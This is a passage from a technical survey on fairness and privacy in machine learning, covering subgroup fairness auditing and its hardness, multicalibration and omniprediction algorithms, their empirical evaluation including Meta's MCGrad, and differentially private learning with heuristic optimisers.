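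Kearns and colleagues used linear regression in place of the oracles. The learner fitted one regression to the cost of predicting 0 and another to the cost of predicting 1, and chose whichever prediction had the lower estimated cost. The auditor did the same with only the protected attributes. The researchers set $C=10$ and tried values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.029.

The error and unfairness fluctuated at first, but most runs had largely settled after 6,000 rounds. The best trade-offs ranged from an error of 0.12 with a measured unfairness of 0.025 to an error of 0.21 with no measured unfairness. An unfairness of 0.025 could mean, for example, that a group's false positive rate is 25 percentage points from the average and its low-crime members make up 10% of all communities. Most of the unfairness could be removed with a fairly small increase in error. In a later run, Kearns and colleagues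 reduced the unfairness from 0.026 to less than 0.005 while the error rose from 0.12 to 0.16.

All these figures describe the training data. Kearns and colleagues bound the difference between unfairness in the data and in the population by a term of order $\sqrt{(d_H+d_G)/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d_H$ and $d_G$ are the VC dimensions of the classifiers and the groups. When the classifiers are halfspaces over 122 attributes and the groups are halfspaces over 18, this term is about 0.27, ten times the largest unfairness in the experiment. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, but the experiment did not measure the classifiers' fairness on new communities.

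### Four data sets

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) added three more data sets in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*. To test whether subgroup fairness needs its own algorithm, they also trained classifiers with a version of Agarwal and colleagues' method that equalised false positive rates for only one attribute at a time. The last column of the table shows how those classifiers did on subgroup fairness.

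| Data set | Records | Protected attributes | Convergence of fictitious play | Training on single attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | good | much worse |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | good, within thousands of rounds | almost as good |
| Adult | 2,021 | 3 | none after about 180,000 rounds | much worse |
| Student | 396 | 5 | poor | much worse |

Fairness gerrymandering thus occurred in practice on three of the four data sets, without anyone intending it. The number of protected attributes does not explain the exception, since Adult has fewer than Law School. On Student, the subgroup algorithm removed all measured unfairness and increased the error by 2 points. Training on single attributes increased the error by more than 3 points and still left an unfairness of 0.002.

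The algorithm did not converge on the Adult dataset, but it was still useful. Each round produces a classifier whose error and unfairness can be measured, so the lender can keep the best ones from the whole run. Kearns and colleagues suggest using the algorithm as a search tool in such cases.

A few of the classifiers trained on single attributes were slightly better than anything the subgroup algorithm found, even on subgroup fairness. This could not happen with exact oracles, so the regressions must have missed better solutions.

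### What a heuristic auditor can prove

If an auditor finds a group with a large disparity, anyone can confirm it by counting, however the auditor found it. If the auditor finds nothing, there may be no such group, or the regression may have missed one. The unfairness that a heuristic auditor reports is therefore only a lower bound. The problem is worse in training than in a single audit, because the learner is not penalised for mistreating groups that the auditor fails to find. Some of the classifiers with no measured unfairness may be unfair to such groups.

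Kearns and colleagues checked this on Communities and Crime in a case small enough for brute force. They used only two protected attributes, the percentages of white and black residents, and tested 400 halfspaces over them in every round. The first classifier's unfairness was as high as 0.028, and it exceeded 0.02 for 61% of the groups. Communities with many white and few black residents had the highest false positive rates. By round 7 the bias had reversed, and by round 13 it had reversed again. After about 1,300 rounds, no group had an unfairness above 0.0028, so the heuristic had not missed any large unfairness. But a regression that works with two attributes may not work as well with 18.

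An exact search avoids this problem. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) expresses the search for the most unfair conjunction as an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers for such problems can take exponential time, but they have improved quickly. To train a fair classifier, the method starts without fairness constraints, then repeatedly finds the most unfair group, adds a constraint for it and solves the problem again. Constraints for fewer than ten groups were often enough.

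Hsu and colleagues doubt that a solver's failure to find an unfair group proves that none exists. Commercial solvers are fast partly because they use rounded arithmetic and complicated shortcuts, and they can wrongly report that a problem has no solution.

Even when the auditor finds a group with a disparity, the disparity may be due to chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) points out that as groups become smaller, the statistical uncertainty about each disparity eventually exceeds the disparity. A training method that ignores this will correct disparities that are only noise, while one that requires strong evidence will leave some real disparities in small groups uncorrected.

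A disparity can also be real without being specific to an intersection of groups. If a model disadvantages women and, separately, older people, older women will do worse than average even though the combination has no extra effect. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul and Jalihal (2026) designed a test for auditing language models that accounts for these separate effects. On average, it flagged 3.0% of 738 subgroups, while the standard criterion flagged 7.1%.

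### Auditing Gaussian data

Kearns and colleagues' hardness results concern worst-case data, so auditing might be easier when the attributes follow a well-behaved distribution. Some algorithms learn halfspaces from Gaussian data, but they are of little use in Kearns and colleagues' reduction. The reduction relies on weak learning, and boosting a weak learner reweights the examples, so the data are no longer Gaussian.

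Hsu and colleagues found a reduction that leaves the data unchanged. If the classifier accepts a share $b$ of all applicants and a share $b_g$ of a group of size $\alpha$, group membership predicts its decisions with accuracy

$$\alpha b+(1-\alpha)(1-b)+2\alpha(b_g-b).$$

Among groups of the same size, only the last term varies, so the classifier most favours the group whose membership best predicts its decisions and most disfavours the group whose membership predicts them worst. The auditor can look for both groups by trying a range of sizes and calling an agnostic learner twice for each.

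This gave the first efficient auditor with a guarantee for a rich class of groups. It applies to Gaussian attributes and *homogeneous* halfspaces, whose boundaries pass through the average applicant. One such group is everyone with an above-average weighted score for age and income. For $d$ attributes, the auditor finds a group whose disparity is within $2\varepsilon$ of the largest, in time $d^{\mathrm{poly}(1/\varepsilon)}$. The running time is polynomial in $d$ for any fixed $\varepsilon$, though the exponent grows quickly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

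This auditor can also show that a classifier is fair, which a heuristic cannot do. Other researchers have developed tests for the data properties that such learning algorithms rely on. If the data pass and the audit finds no significant disparity, the lender can be confident that no group in the class suffers one. But every homogeneous halfspace contains exactly half the population, so the guarantee does not cover small minorities.

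Hsu and colleagues proved that auditing for halfspaces of any size is hard even with Gaussian data. Their proof uses a classifier that divides the population into narrow stripes perpendicular to a secret direction in the space of attributes. It accepts and refuses alternate stripes, with a little noise. The unfairness to some halfspace with its boundary in the right place is then proportional to the width of the stripes. To anyone who does not know the direction, the decisions look like coin tosses, which would be perfectly fair to every halfspace.

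An algorithm that efficiently told the two apart would also solve *learning with errors*, a problem about noisy equations with a hidden solution. Cryptographers build encryption schemes on the assumption that this problem is hard. Under a strong form of that assumption, no polynomial-time auditor can reliably determine whether an unfair group exists, even if it need not identify the group.

*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extended these results to the homogeneous halfspaces that the efficient auditor handles. That auditor can achieve any fixed error, but under the same assumption, no polynomial-time auditor can guarantee an error that shrinks as fast as $1/(\log d)^{1/2+c}$ for any $c>0$.

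## Multicalibration: predictions that are right on average within every group

Subgroup fairness limits how differently a lender's decisions treat different groups. Many lenders base these decisions on a score that estimates the probability that an applicant will repay. Instead of constraining the decisions, we can require the scores to be accurate within every group. A score is *calibrated* if 60% of the people who score 0.6 repay, 80% of those who score 0.8 repay, and so on. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced *multicalibration*, which requires the score to be calibrated within every group in a large class of overlapping groups.

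Scores that are calibrated within a few large groups can still be unfair. Suppose 1,000 applicants from one town all score 0.6, and 600 of them repay, so the score is calibrated for the town. But 400 of the applicants have steady jobs, and 90% of those 400 repay, compared with 40% of the others. A lender who approves only scores above 0.7 would refuse all 1,000. Multicalibration rules out these scores if the class of groups includes the town's residents with steady jobs.

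Write $p(x)$ for the score of applicant $x$, and $y=1$ if the applicant repays. The predictor $p$ is $\alpha$-multicalibrated on a class of groups $\mathcal G$ if

$$\big|\,\mathbb E[\,y\mid x\in g,\ p(x)=v\,]-v\,\big|\le\alpha$$

for every group $g\in\mathcal G$ and every score $v$, after we leave out at most a fraction $\alpha$ of each group's members. This exception covers scores that too few people receive to check.

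### Correcting one group at a time

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly finds a group with wrong scores and corrects them. Call the members of one group whose scores lie in one narrow band a *cell*. The algorithm does the following:

1. Give everyone a score of 1/2, and divide the range from 0 to 1 into bands of width $\lambda$.
2. Look for a cell that contains at least a fraction $\alpha\lambda$ of its group and whose average score differs from its repayment rate by more than $\alpha$.
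3. Add the difference to every score in the cell, cutting off any result below 0 or above 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such cell remains. Then replace the scores in each band with their average.

There are $1/\lambda$ bands, so the cells that step 2 ignores contain at most a fraction $\alpha$ of any group. The averaging in step 4 can raise the tolerance from $\alpha$ to $\alpha+\lambda$.

Suppose the town's applicants have reached a score of 0.6, and the groups are the whole town and its residents with steady jobs:

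| | People | Repaid | Score | After one correction | After two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 400 | 360 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| No steady job | 600 | 240 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total squared error | | | 240 | 204 | 180 |

The first correction adds 0.3 to the scores of people with steady jobs. This spoils the calibration of the town as a whole, because only people without steady jobs still score 0.6, and 40% of them repay. The second correction therefore lowers their scores by 0.2.

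Since one correction can make another necessary, it is not obvious that the process ever ends. The last row of the table explains why it does. If a cell has $m$ people and its repayment rate exceeds its average score by $\delta$, adding $\delta$ to every score changes the squared error to

$$\sum(y-p-\delta)^2=\sum(y-p)^2-2\delta\sum(y-p)+m\delta^2=\sum(y-p)^2-m\delta^2,$$

because $\sum(y-p)=m\delta$. The first correction lowers the error by $400\times0.3^2=36$ and the second by $600\times0.2^2=24$. Cutting off scores at 0 and 1 can only lower it further.

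Let there be $n$ people, and let every group contain at least a fraction $\gamma$ of them. Each corrected cell then has at least $\alpha\lambda\gamma n$ people and an error of more than $\alpha$, so each correction lowers the squared error by at least $\alpha^3\lambda\gamma n$. The squared error starts at $n/4$ and cannot fall below zero, so there are at most

$$\frac{1}{4\alpha^3\lambda\gamma}$$

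corrections, however many groups there are. If $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are all 0.1, the bound is 25,000. The lender stores the corrections and applies them in order to each new applicant.

The scores should also be right for new applicants, which requires a lot of data. Each cell depends on earlier corrections, which were computed from the same records, so it is easy to overfit. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit overfitting by adding noise to the comparisons, a technique from data privacy. Their bound on the number of records needed is still of order $\ln|\mathcal G|/(\alpha^{11/2}\gamma^{3/2})$. For the 387 million conjunctions of 18 attributes, with $\alpha=\gamma=0.1$, this is about 200 million records, ignoring constants.

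### Searching for the group with an oracle

Checking every group in step 2 takes too long, so the algorithm can run the auditor's search from the previous section separately in each band. One call to a CSC oracle finds the group with the largest total of $y-p(x)$, whose members are underrated, and a second call finds the most overrated group. With ten bands, a complete search takes 20 calls.

The auditor only needs to be a weak agnostic learner. The rule it returns need not be one of the groups in $\mathcal G$, because any rule that correlates with the errors gives a correction that lowers the squared error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also proved the converse, that an efficient algorithm for multicalibration would give an efficient weak agnostic learner. This is because if membership in some group predicts a set of labels better than chance, the scores of a multicalibrated predictor must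 do so too. Multicalibration is therefore hard in the worst case, as weak agnostic learning is.

### Accuracy and error rates

The lender can start from the scores of an existing model instead of 1/2. Every correction lowers the squared error on the records, so multicalibration hardly reduces accuracy by this measure, but demographic parity and equalised odds can force a lender to make worse predictions.

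Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the difference with weather forecasts. A forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts match how often it rained in each city, but on dry days they gave the first city a much higher chance of rain. A rule that required equal errors on dry days would penalise the forecaster. The researchers accept that equal error rates can be the right goal when the data reflect past discrimination. Multicalibration does not correct for such discrimination, because it measures predictions against the recorded outcomes.

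### One predictor for many losses

A lender's costs can change after it has trained a model. If a default costs £1,000 and a repaid loan earns £150, the lender should approve anyone whose probability of repaying exceeds $1{,}000/1{,}150$, or 87%. If the lender can recover more of the money, so that a default costs only £300, the threshold falls to 67%. With a CSC oracle, the lender would have to train a new classifier for each set of costs. In 2022, Gopalan and colleagues introduced the *omnipredictor*, a single predictor that works for every set of costs.

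Let $\ell(a,y)$ be the loss from action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and let $k_\ell(v)$ be the action with the lowest expected loss if the applicant repays with probability $v$. The predictor $p$ is an omnipredictor for a class of losses $\mathcal L$ and a class of hypotheses $\mathcal H$ if

$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(k_\ell(p(x)),y)\big]\le\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathbb E\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }\ell\in\mathcal L .$$

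The lender turns scores into decisions with $k_\ell$, which requires no new data or training.

Gopalan and colleagues proved that multicalibrated predictors are omnipredictors for all convex losses that do not change too quickly. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, explain the connection through an imaginary world in which each applicant repays with probability exactly $p(x)$. In that world $k_\ell(p(x))$ is the best possible action for everyone, so no hypothesis can beat it. It remains to show that losses in the real world are almost the same. Let $\Delta(a)=\ell(a,1)-\ell(a,0)$. For any rule $a(x)$, the expected losses in the two worlds differ by

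$$\mathbb E\big[\Delta(a(x))\,(y-p(x))\big].$$

For the lender's own rule, $\Delta(k_\ell(p(x)))$ depends only on the score. If the scores are calibrated, $y-p(x)$ averages about zero at each score, so the difference is small. For a yes/no hypothesis $h$, $\Delta(h(x))$ takes one value for applicants approved under $h$ and another for those refused. The difference for $h$ is therefore also small if $y-p(x)$ averages about zero in each of these two groups, which multicalibration guarantees if both groups belong to $\mathcal G$. If both differences are at most $\varepsilon$, the lender's loss exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most $2\varepsilon$.

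This argument works under a weaker condition than multicalibration. The scores must be calibrated for the whole population, but within each group they only need to be right on average over all scores, which is called *multiaccuracy*.

### Forecasts in sequence

When applicants arrive one at a time, an adversary may choose both the applicant $x_t$ and the outcome $y_t$. The lender announces a forecast $p_t$ from a grid, such as 0, 0.1, …, 1, and then learns the outcome. The lender must randomise, because otherwise an adversary could make everyone with a forecast below 0.5 repay and everyone else default. The *$\ell_1$-multicalibration error* after $T$ rounds is

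$$\max_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \frac1T\sum_v\Big|\sum_{t:\,p_t=v}g(x_t)\,(y_t-p_t)\Big| .$$

Early algorithms for this problem checked every group in every round. Garg, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, replaced these checks with an online regression oracle, the kind that SquareCB uses for contextual bandits. Suppose that in the rounds with forecast $v$, the errors $y-v$ correlate with some function $f$ whose values lie between −1 and 1, so that $f(x)(y-v)$ averages $c$. Adding the correction $cf(x)$ to the forecast in those rounds would have lowered the mean squared error by at least $2c^2-c^2=c^2$. A forecaster is therefore multicalibrated if no such correction would have lowered the error in the rounds that share a forecast. Garg and colleagues run one copy of the oracle for each possible forecast and update one copy per round.

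For linear functions, the algorithm's omniprediction regret per round is of order $T^{-1/8}$. Ignoring constants, reducing it to 0.1 takes 100 million rounds, compared with 100 at a rate of $T^{-1/2}$. Garg and colleagues also gave an algorithm that achieves $T^{-1/2}$ for finite classes of yes/no hypotheses, but it does not use an oracle. They left open whether an oracle-efficient algorithm could match it. Their own oracle-efficient approach cannot, because it pursues a stronger goal, competing with a different hypothesis and loss for each forecast, and they proved that $T^{-1/2}$ is impossible for that goal.

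### Balancing against a test

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, gave a short general method. They measure errors with a class of test functions $h(x,p)$, which can depend on both the applicant and the forecast. In each round, a no-regret learner proposes a test $h_t$, aiming to maximise the total of $h_t(x_t,p_t)(y_t-p_t)$ over all rounds. The forecaster sees $h_t$, then chooses a distribution over forecasts that keeps the expected value of that round's term close to zero, whatever the outcome.

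For yes/no outcomes this is easy. If the test is positive or zero at a forecast of 1, the forecaster can choose 1, since $y-1$ is never positive. If the test is negative or zero at 0, it can choose 0. Otherwise the test is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so its sign changes somewhere in between. Suppose it equals 0.6 at a forecast of 0.4 and −0.2 at 0.5. The forecaster picks 0.4 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 with probability 3/4, and the expected value is

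$$0.15\,(y-0.4)-0.15\,(y-0.5)=0.015$$

for either outcome. A finer grid makes it smaller still. Because the learner has low regret, no fixed test could have earned much more than the proposed ones, which earned almost nothing. The multicalibration error therefore exceeds the learner's regret by at most the small balancing errors.

When outcomes are vectors, the balancing step is an *expected variational inequality*, for which efficient solvers exist. Farina and Perdomo proved that any efficient multicalibration algorithm could be used to solve such problems, so this step is unavoidable. If the learner's regret is of order $\sqrt T$, the error per round is of order $T^{-1/2}$, which answers the many-dimensional version of Garg and colleagues' question for multicalibration. The $\ell_1$ error is harder to control because it corresponds to tests that can treat every forecast differently. For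 one-dimensional outcomes, Farina and Perdomo's method gives a rate of $T^{-1/3}$ for this error.

### Offline oracles and faster omniprediction

Farina and Perdomo assume a learner that already works online. In *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online ℓ1-Multicalibration*, Ghuge, Muthukumar and Singla (2025) instead use an oracle that works on a fixed data set. To remove the absolute values from the $\ell_1$ error, they let the learner choose one group, and a sign of $+1$ or $-1$ for each possible forecast. The oracle finds the group and signs with the largest total on past data. Generalised FTPL adds noise to these totals, so the algorithm needs one call per round.

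Its error is of order $T^{-1/4}$ up to logarithmic factors. This bound requires binary group membership, and either the adversary must reveal the inputs in advance or the inputs must satisfy a separation condition. Ghuge and colleagues also achieve a rate of $T^{-1/3}$ without restricting the inputs, but only by listing every group.

Okoroafor and colleagues reached $T^{-1/2}$ for omniprediction by weakening the calibration requirement. The $\ell_1$ error adds up the size of the error at every forecast, so errors at neighbouring forecasts cannot cancel. In the online setting, this makes calibration slower to achieve than low regret for a single loss. Okoroafor and colleagues proved that omniprediction only needs errors to cancel on each side of every threshold, because any loss, combined with its best action $k_\ell$, behaves like a mixture of simple decisions that depend on whether the forecast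 exceeds a threshold. For example, if forecasts of 0.60 are slightly too low and equally common forecasts of 0.61 are slightly too high, the errors harm hardly any decisions.

For a finite class, the regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log|\mathcal H|}$ up to logarithmic factors in $T$, about the same as for one loss. For larger classes, the method uses an online version of a weak agnostic learner. Another algorithm, for fixed data sets, uses an ordinary ERM oracle. The number of examples it needs is close to the roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ needed to minimise a single loss, whereas an earlier method needed on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{10}$.

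The rates compare as follows, up to logarithmic factors:

| Result | Goal | Oracle | Error per round | Error per round if the learner can list the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | omniprediction | online regression | $T^{-1/8}$ for linear functions | $T^{-1/2}$ |
| Ghuge and colleagues | $\ell_1$-multicalibration, restricted inputs | offline search over groups | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{-1/3}$ |
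| Okoroafor and colleagues | omniprediction | online weak agnostic learner | $T^{-1/2}$ | $T^{-1/2}$ |
| Farina and Perdomo | multicalibration for a class of tests | any no-regret learner | $T^{-1/2}$ if the learner's regret is $\sqrt T$ | $T^{-1/2}$ |

The two methods that reach $T^{-1/2}$ assume an online learner, and Hazan and Koren's lower bound shows that we cannot, in general, build one efficiently from an offline optimiser. Online methods are also useful for fixed data sets. Farina and Perdomo point out that a lender can feed its records to an online algorithm one at a time and needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ of them, whereas the known methods that correct one group at a time need far more.

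### Regret within every group

A lender who needs decisions rather than probabilities can ask for low regret within every group. Deng and colleagues define the regret on group $g$ as

$$\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \sum_{t:\,x_t\in g}\big(\ell(\hat y_t,y_t)-\ell(h(x_t),y_t)\big),$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the learner's prediction. The best hypothesis can differ from group to group. Because groups overlap, the lender cannot simply run a separate algorithm for each.

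Earlier methods had to list the groups, even when they used an oracle for the hypotheses. Deng and colleagues use a joint oracle that returns a group and a hypothesis together. FTPL calls this oracle to find pairs where the hypothesis would have done much better than the learner on that group. The learner then solves a small game to choose a prediction that limits its regret on those pairs.

When the only group contains everyone, the problem is ordinary online learning, so no efficient algorithm can succeed against every adversary. For smoothed inputs, Deng and colleagues achieve regret of order $\sqrt{dT/\sigma}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ bounds the VC dimensions of the groups and the hypotheses. Their algorithm must sample from the base distribution. For independent data, they also give a simpler method that avoids this sampling, but its regret is of order $T^{2/3}$.

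When both classes are finite and the learner sees a set of $N$ future inputs in advance, the regret on group $g$ is of order $N^{1/4}\sqrt{T_g\log(|\mathcal H||\mathcal G|)}$, where $T_g$ is the number of rounds in which a member of $g$ appears. For small groups, this is better than a bound of order $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the total number of rounds. If 300 of 100,000 applicants belong to a group, a bound of $\sqrt T\approx316$ mistakes would hold even if the learner were wrong about all 300.

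### Post-processing compared with ordinary training

Hansen, Devic and colleagues tested whether multicalibration algorithms improve on ordinary training in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024). They ran these algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tabular data sets, with 10 to 20 groups in each. The table shows the calibration error of the worst group on MEPS, a data set about medical visits. The game-based algorithm is a later method in which two online learners play against each other. *Isotonic regression* replaces the scores with the best-fitting increasing function of them, without using the groups.

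| Model | Ordinary training | Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm | Game-based algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

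Neither multicalibration algorithm significantly improved the first three models, whose scores were already well calibrated overall. Both helped the last two, although isotonic regression provided most of the improvement for naive Bayes. The 0.104 in every row is suspicious. Accuracy was also 83.5% each time, probably because the chosen settings used all the data for post-processing and left none for training the model. That accuracy is close to the roughly 83% from always predicting the more common outcome, and below the 86.4% that the neural network achieved alone.

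Dividing the data is difficult because post-processing needs records that the model was not trained on. For neural networks on a data set of mortgage applications, holding back 40% of the training data gave the best calibration in the worst group, but accuracy was highest with 10% held back, by about two percentage points over the 40% split.

Post-processing did better on images and text, where more data were available. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six cases, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for an image model on tissue scans. But isotonic regression sometimes did better. For a language model that detected toxic comments, isotonic regression reduced the worst group's error from 0.060 to 0.032, while both multicalibration algorithms reduced it to 0.043.

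*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) gives a theoretical reason why ordinary training can be enough. Every correction lowers the squared error, so if a model is flexible enough to include these corrections and training has minimised its error, little is left to correct. Hansen and colleagues note that the proof assumes an idealised training procedure. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty with post-processing to the bands, because the algorithms must round their predictions to a finite set of values at every step.

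### Deployment at Meta

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees in place of the oracle. It gives the trees the existing model's score as an extra feature, so a branch can pick out people with steady jobs and scores between 0.55 and 0.65, which is effectively a cell. The corrections change the scores, so MCGrad trains new trees on the new scores and stops when the error on held-out data rises. Users only have to list the features that may define the groups.

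On 11 public data sets, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error of a logistic regression model by 56% on average, measured over a large collection of automatically generated groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm reduced it by 1.4%. On small sets of hand-picked groups, MCGrad reduced the error by 54% and the older algorithm by 36%, even though only the older algorithm was given the list of groups. But MCGrad uses trees, which are more flexible than logistic regression, so some of the improvement may come from adding a better model. MCGrad is also much faster, taking about 20 microseconds per prediction with 1,000 groups, compared with about 5,000 for the older algorithm.

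That objection is weaker for 27 models on one of Meta's platforms, because these were already boosted trees with scores calibrated by Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve to the scores. In live tests, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of the 27. On a second platform, MCGrad reduced the overall calibration error of 86% of 120 models, with a median reduction of 54%. These production figures measure overall performance, so the evidence about groups comes from the public data sets.

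Stopping early is meant to prevent harm, but it did not always do so. In a second round of measurements on 65 models, the calibration error rose by at least 26% for the worst-affected tenth. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse in the first round and found that most of the failures came from mistakes in setting up the data, such as training and testing on different populations.

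## Private learning when the optimiser may fail

Tax and colleagues could tell which of Meta's models MCGrad had made worse, because they could measure calibration on new data. A lender that wants to protect its borrowers' privacy has no comparable test. Its published lending rule may reveal a borrower's record without becoming less accurate, so the lender may not notice. The lender therefore needs a proof of privacy, but a proof that assumes a perfect optimiser may guarantee nothing when a heuristic is used instead. Neel, Roth and Wu (2018), in *How to Use Heuristics for Differential Privacy*, showed how to use heuristics without this assumption.

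### Differential privacy

Suppose a lender reports that 103 of its 1,000 borrowers defaulted. Anyone who knows whether each borrower except Maria defaulted can work out whether she did. The lender can prevent this by adding *Laplace* noise, whose probability density at $z$ is proportional to $e^{-|z|/b}$, where $b$ is the scale. With a scale of 10, the published number is off by 10 on average. Maria's record then changes the probability of any published number by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, or 1.105. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that Maria had defaulted can raise that estimate to at most 11% after seeing the published number.

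This is an example of *differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. A randomised algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[A(S)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(S')\in E]+\delta$$

for any two data sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set $E$ of possible outputs. The noisy count has $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$. A positive $\delta$ allows rare exceptions. Anything that someone later computes from the output alone is just as private as the output.

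### Accuracy can be tested, but privacy must be proved

The definition covers every pair of neighbouring data sets, including ones that the lender will never see. An attack that recovers Maria's record from the published rule shows that the algorithm was not very private, but if the known attacks fail, a better one may still succeed. A heuristic fairness auditor gives the same kind of one-sided evidence. However, a lender can retrain an unfair classifier, but it cannot take back published information.

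In their accuracy theorems, Neel and colleagues assume that the optimiser works, because the lender can measure accuracy on its own data. But they want privacy to hold even if an adversary controls the optimiser, and they call this *robust* differential privacy.

### The perturbed minimum

A private learner could add independent noise to every hypothesis's mistake count and publish the hypothesis with the lowest noisy count. This takes as many random numbers as there are hypotheses. Neel and colleagues share a few random numbers among all the hypotheses, as generalised FTPL does for auctions. They need a *separator set*, which is a list of $m$ points such that any two hypotheses disagree on at least one of them. For conjunctions of conditions from a list of 100, without negations, 100 invented borrowers who each fail a different condition form such a set. The algorithm does the following:

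1. Give every real borrower a weight of 1.
2. Label every invented borrower "repaid" and draw a weight for each from the Laplace distribution with scale $2m/\varepsilon$. (A negative weight has the same effect as a positive weight with the opposite label.)
3. Call the ERM oracle once on all these examples and publish the rule it returns.

To see why this hides Maria's record, suppose some draw of the noise leads to rule $h$. Replacing her record with someone else's can reduce $h$'s lead over another rule by at most 2, which happens if $h$ gains a mistake and the other rule loses one. We can make up for this by moving every invented borrower's weight by 2 in $h$'s favour, down if $h$ is wrong about that borrower and up if $h$ is right. Every other rule disagrees with $h$ about at least one invented borrower, so $h$'s lead over it grows by at least 2 and $h$ still wins. Moving one weight by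 2 changes its probability density by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/m}$, so moving all $m$ changes the joint density by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. Every draw that leads to $h$ with Maria's record therefore has an almost equally likely counterpart that leads to $h$ without it.

The 2018 paper sets the noise scale at $m/\varepsilon$, half as much, because its proof allows for a change of only 1 in the lead. With two rules and one invented borrower, a direct calculation shows that this can make an outcome $2e^\varepsilon-1$ times as likely, more than the permitted $e^\varepsilon$. The smaller noise gives a privacy guarantee of only $2\varepsilon$. Testing the published rules' accuracy would not have revealed the error, since less noise makes them more accurate.

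With probability at least $1-\beta$, the published rule's error on the $n$ real records exceeds the lowest possible by at most

$$\frac{2m^2\ln(m/\beta)}{\varepsilon n}.$$

For 100 conditions, $\varepsilon=1$ and 95% confidence, the lender needs about three million records to come within 5 percentage points. The *exponential mechanism*, which picks a rule that makes $k$ mistakes with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon k/2}$, needs only about 2,900 records but has to evaluate all $2^{100}$ rules. Gaussian noise reduces $m^2$ to about $m^{1.5}$ but requires allowing a small $\delta$.

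The privacy proof requires the oracle to return the rule with the lowest noisy count. Suppose a solver returns "refuse everyone" whenever it fails, and that including Maria's record makes it fail whatever the noise. Anyone who sees this rule can then infer that her record is in the data.

### Certifiable heuristics

Some heuristics can confirm that they have succeeded. Branch-and-bound solvers for integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers, divide a problem into parts and calculate a limit on how good a solution in each part could be. If no part can contain a better solution than the best found so far, that solution is optimal. If time runs out first, the solver reports failure. Neel and colleagues call such heuristics *certifiable*. Logistic regression is not certifiable as a method for minimising mistakes, because it returns a classifier without showing whether another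 would make fewer.

Reporting failures does not by itself protect privacy. If the solver fails only when Maria's record is present, the report gives her away. The lender also cannot check in advance that failures are rare on its data, because replacing one record might raise the failure rate from 0 to 100%. The paper's conversion gets around both problems:

1. Divide the records at random into $K$ equal pieces.
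2. Run the private algorithm many times on each piece, with a very small privacy parameter. A piece passes only if the solver succeeds every time.
3. Count the pieces that pass and add Laplace noise. If the noisy count is too low, publish only the word "fail".
4. Otherwise, pick a passing piece at random and publish one of its results.

Maria's record is in one piece, so it changes the count by at most 1, which the noise hides. Her record can also determine whether that piece passes and so has a chance of supplying the published rule. This would threaten her privacy if her piece tended to produce rules that no other piece would. The small privacy parameter prevents this by making the algorithm so insensitive to individual records that two random pieces of the same data almost always give any outcome probabilities within a constant factor of each other. Adding or removing one piece among more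 than $1/\varepsilon$ then has only a small effect on the probability of any outcome.

If the solver fails often, the converted algorithm now outputs "fail" instead of leaking data, so the lender can see the problem. But for $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the theorem's constants require about 1,100 pieces and 280 billion solver calls. The error bound also falls only as $1/\sqrt n$, so with 100 conditions the lender would need about $2\times10^{18}$ records to come within 5 percentage points. Neel and colleagues leave open whether so many calls and records are necessary. The conversion also relies on correct certificates, and commercial solvers can be wrong, as Hsu and colleagues warned when discussing audits.

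### A barrier for general classes

Some classes, such as income thresholds over all real numbers, are easy to learn but impossible to learn privately, even with unlimited time. Noga Alon and colleagues proved in 2018 that private learning requires a finite Littlestone dimension, and Mark Bun, Roi Livni and Shay Moran later proved that a finite dimension is also enough. Neel and colleagues asked whether an ERM oracle makes private learning efficient whenever it is possible.

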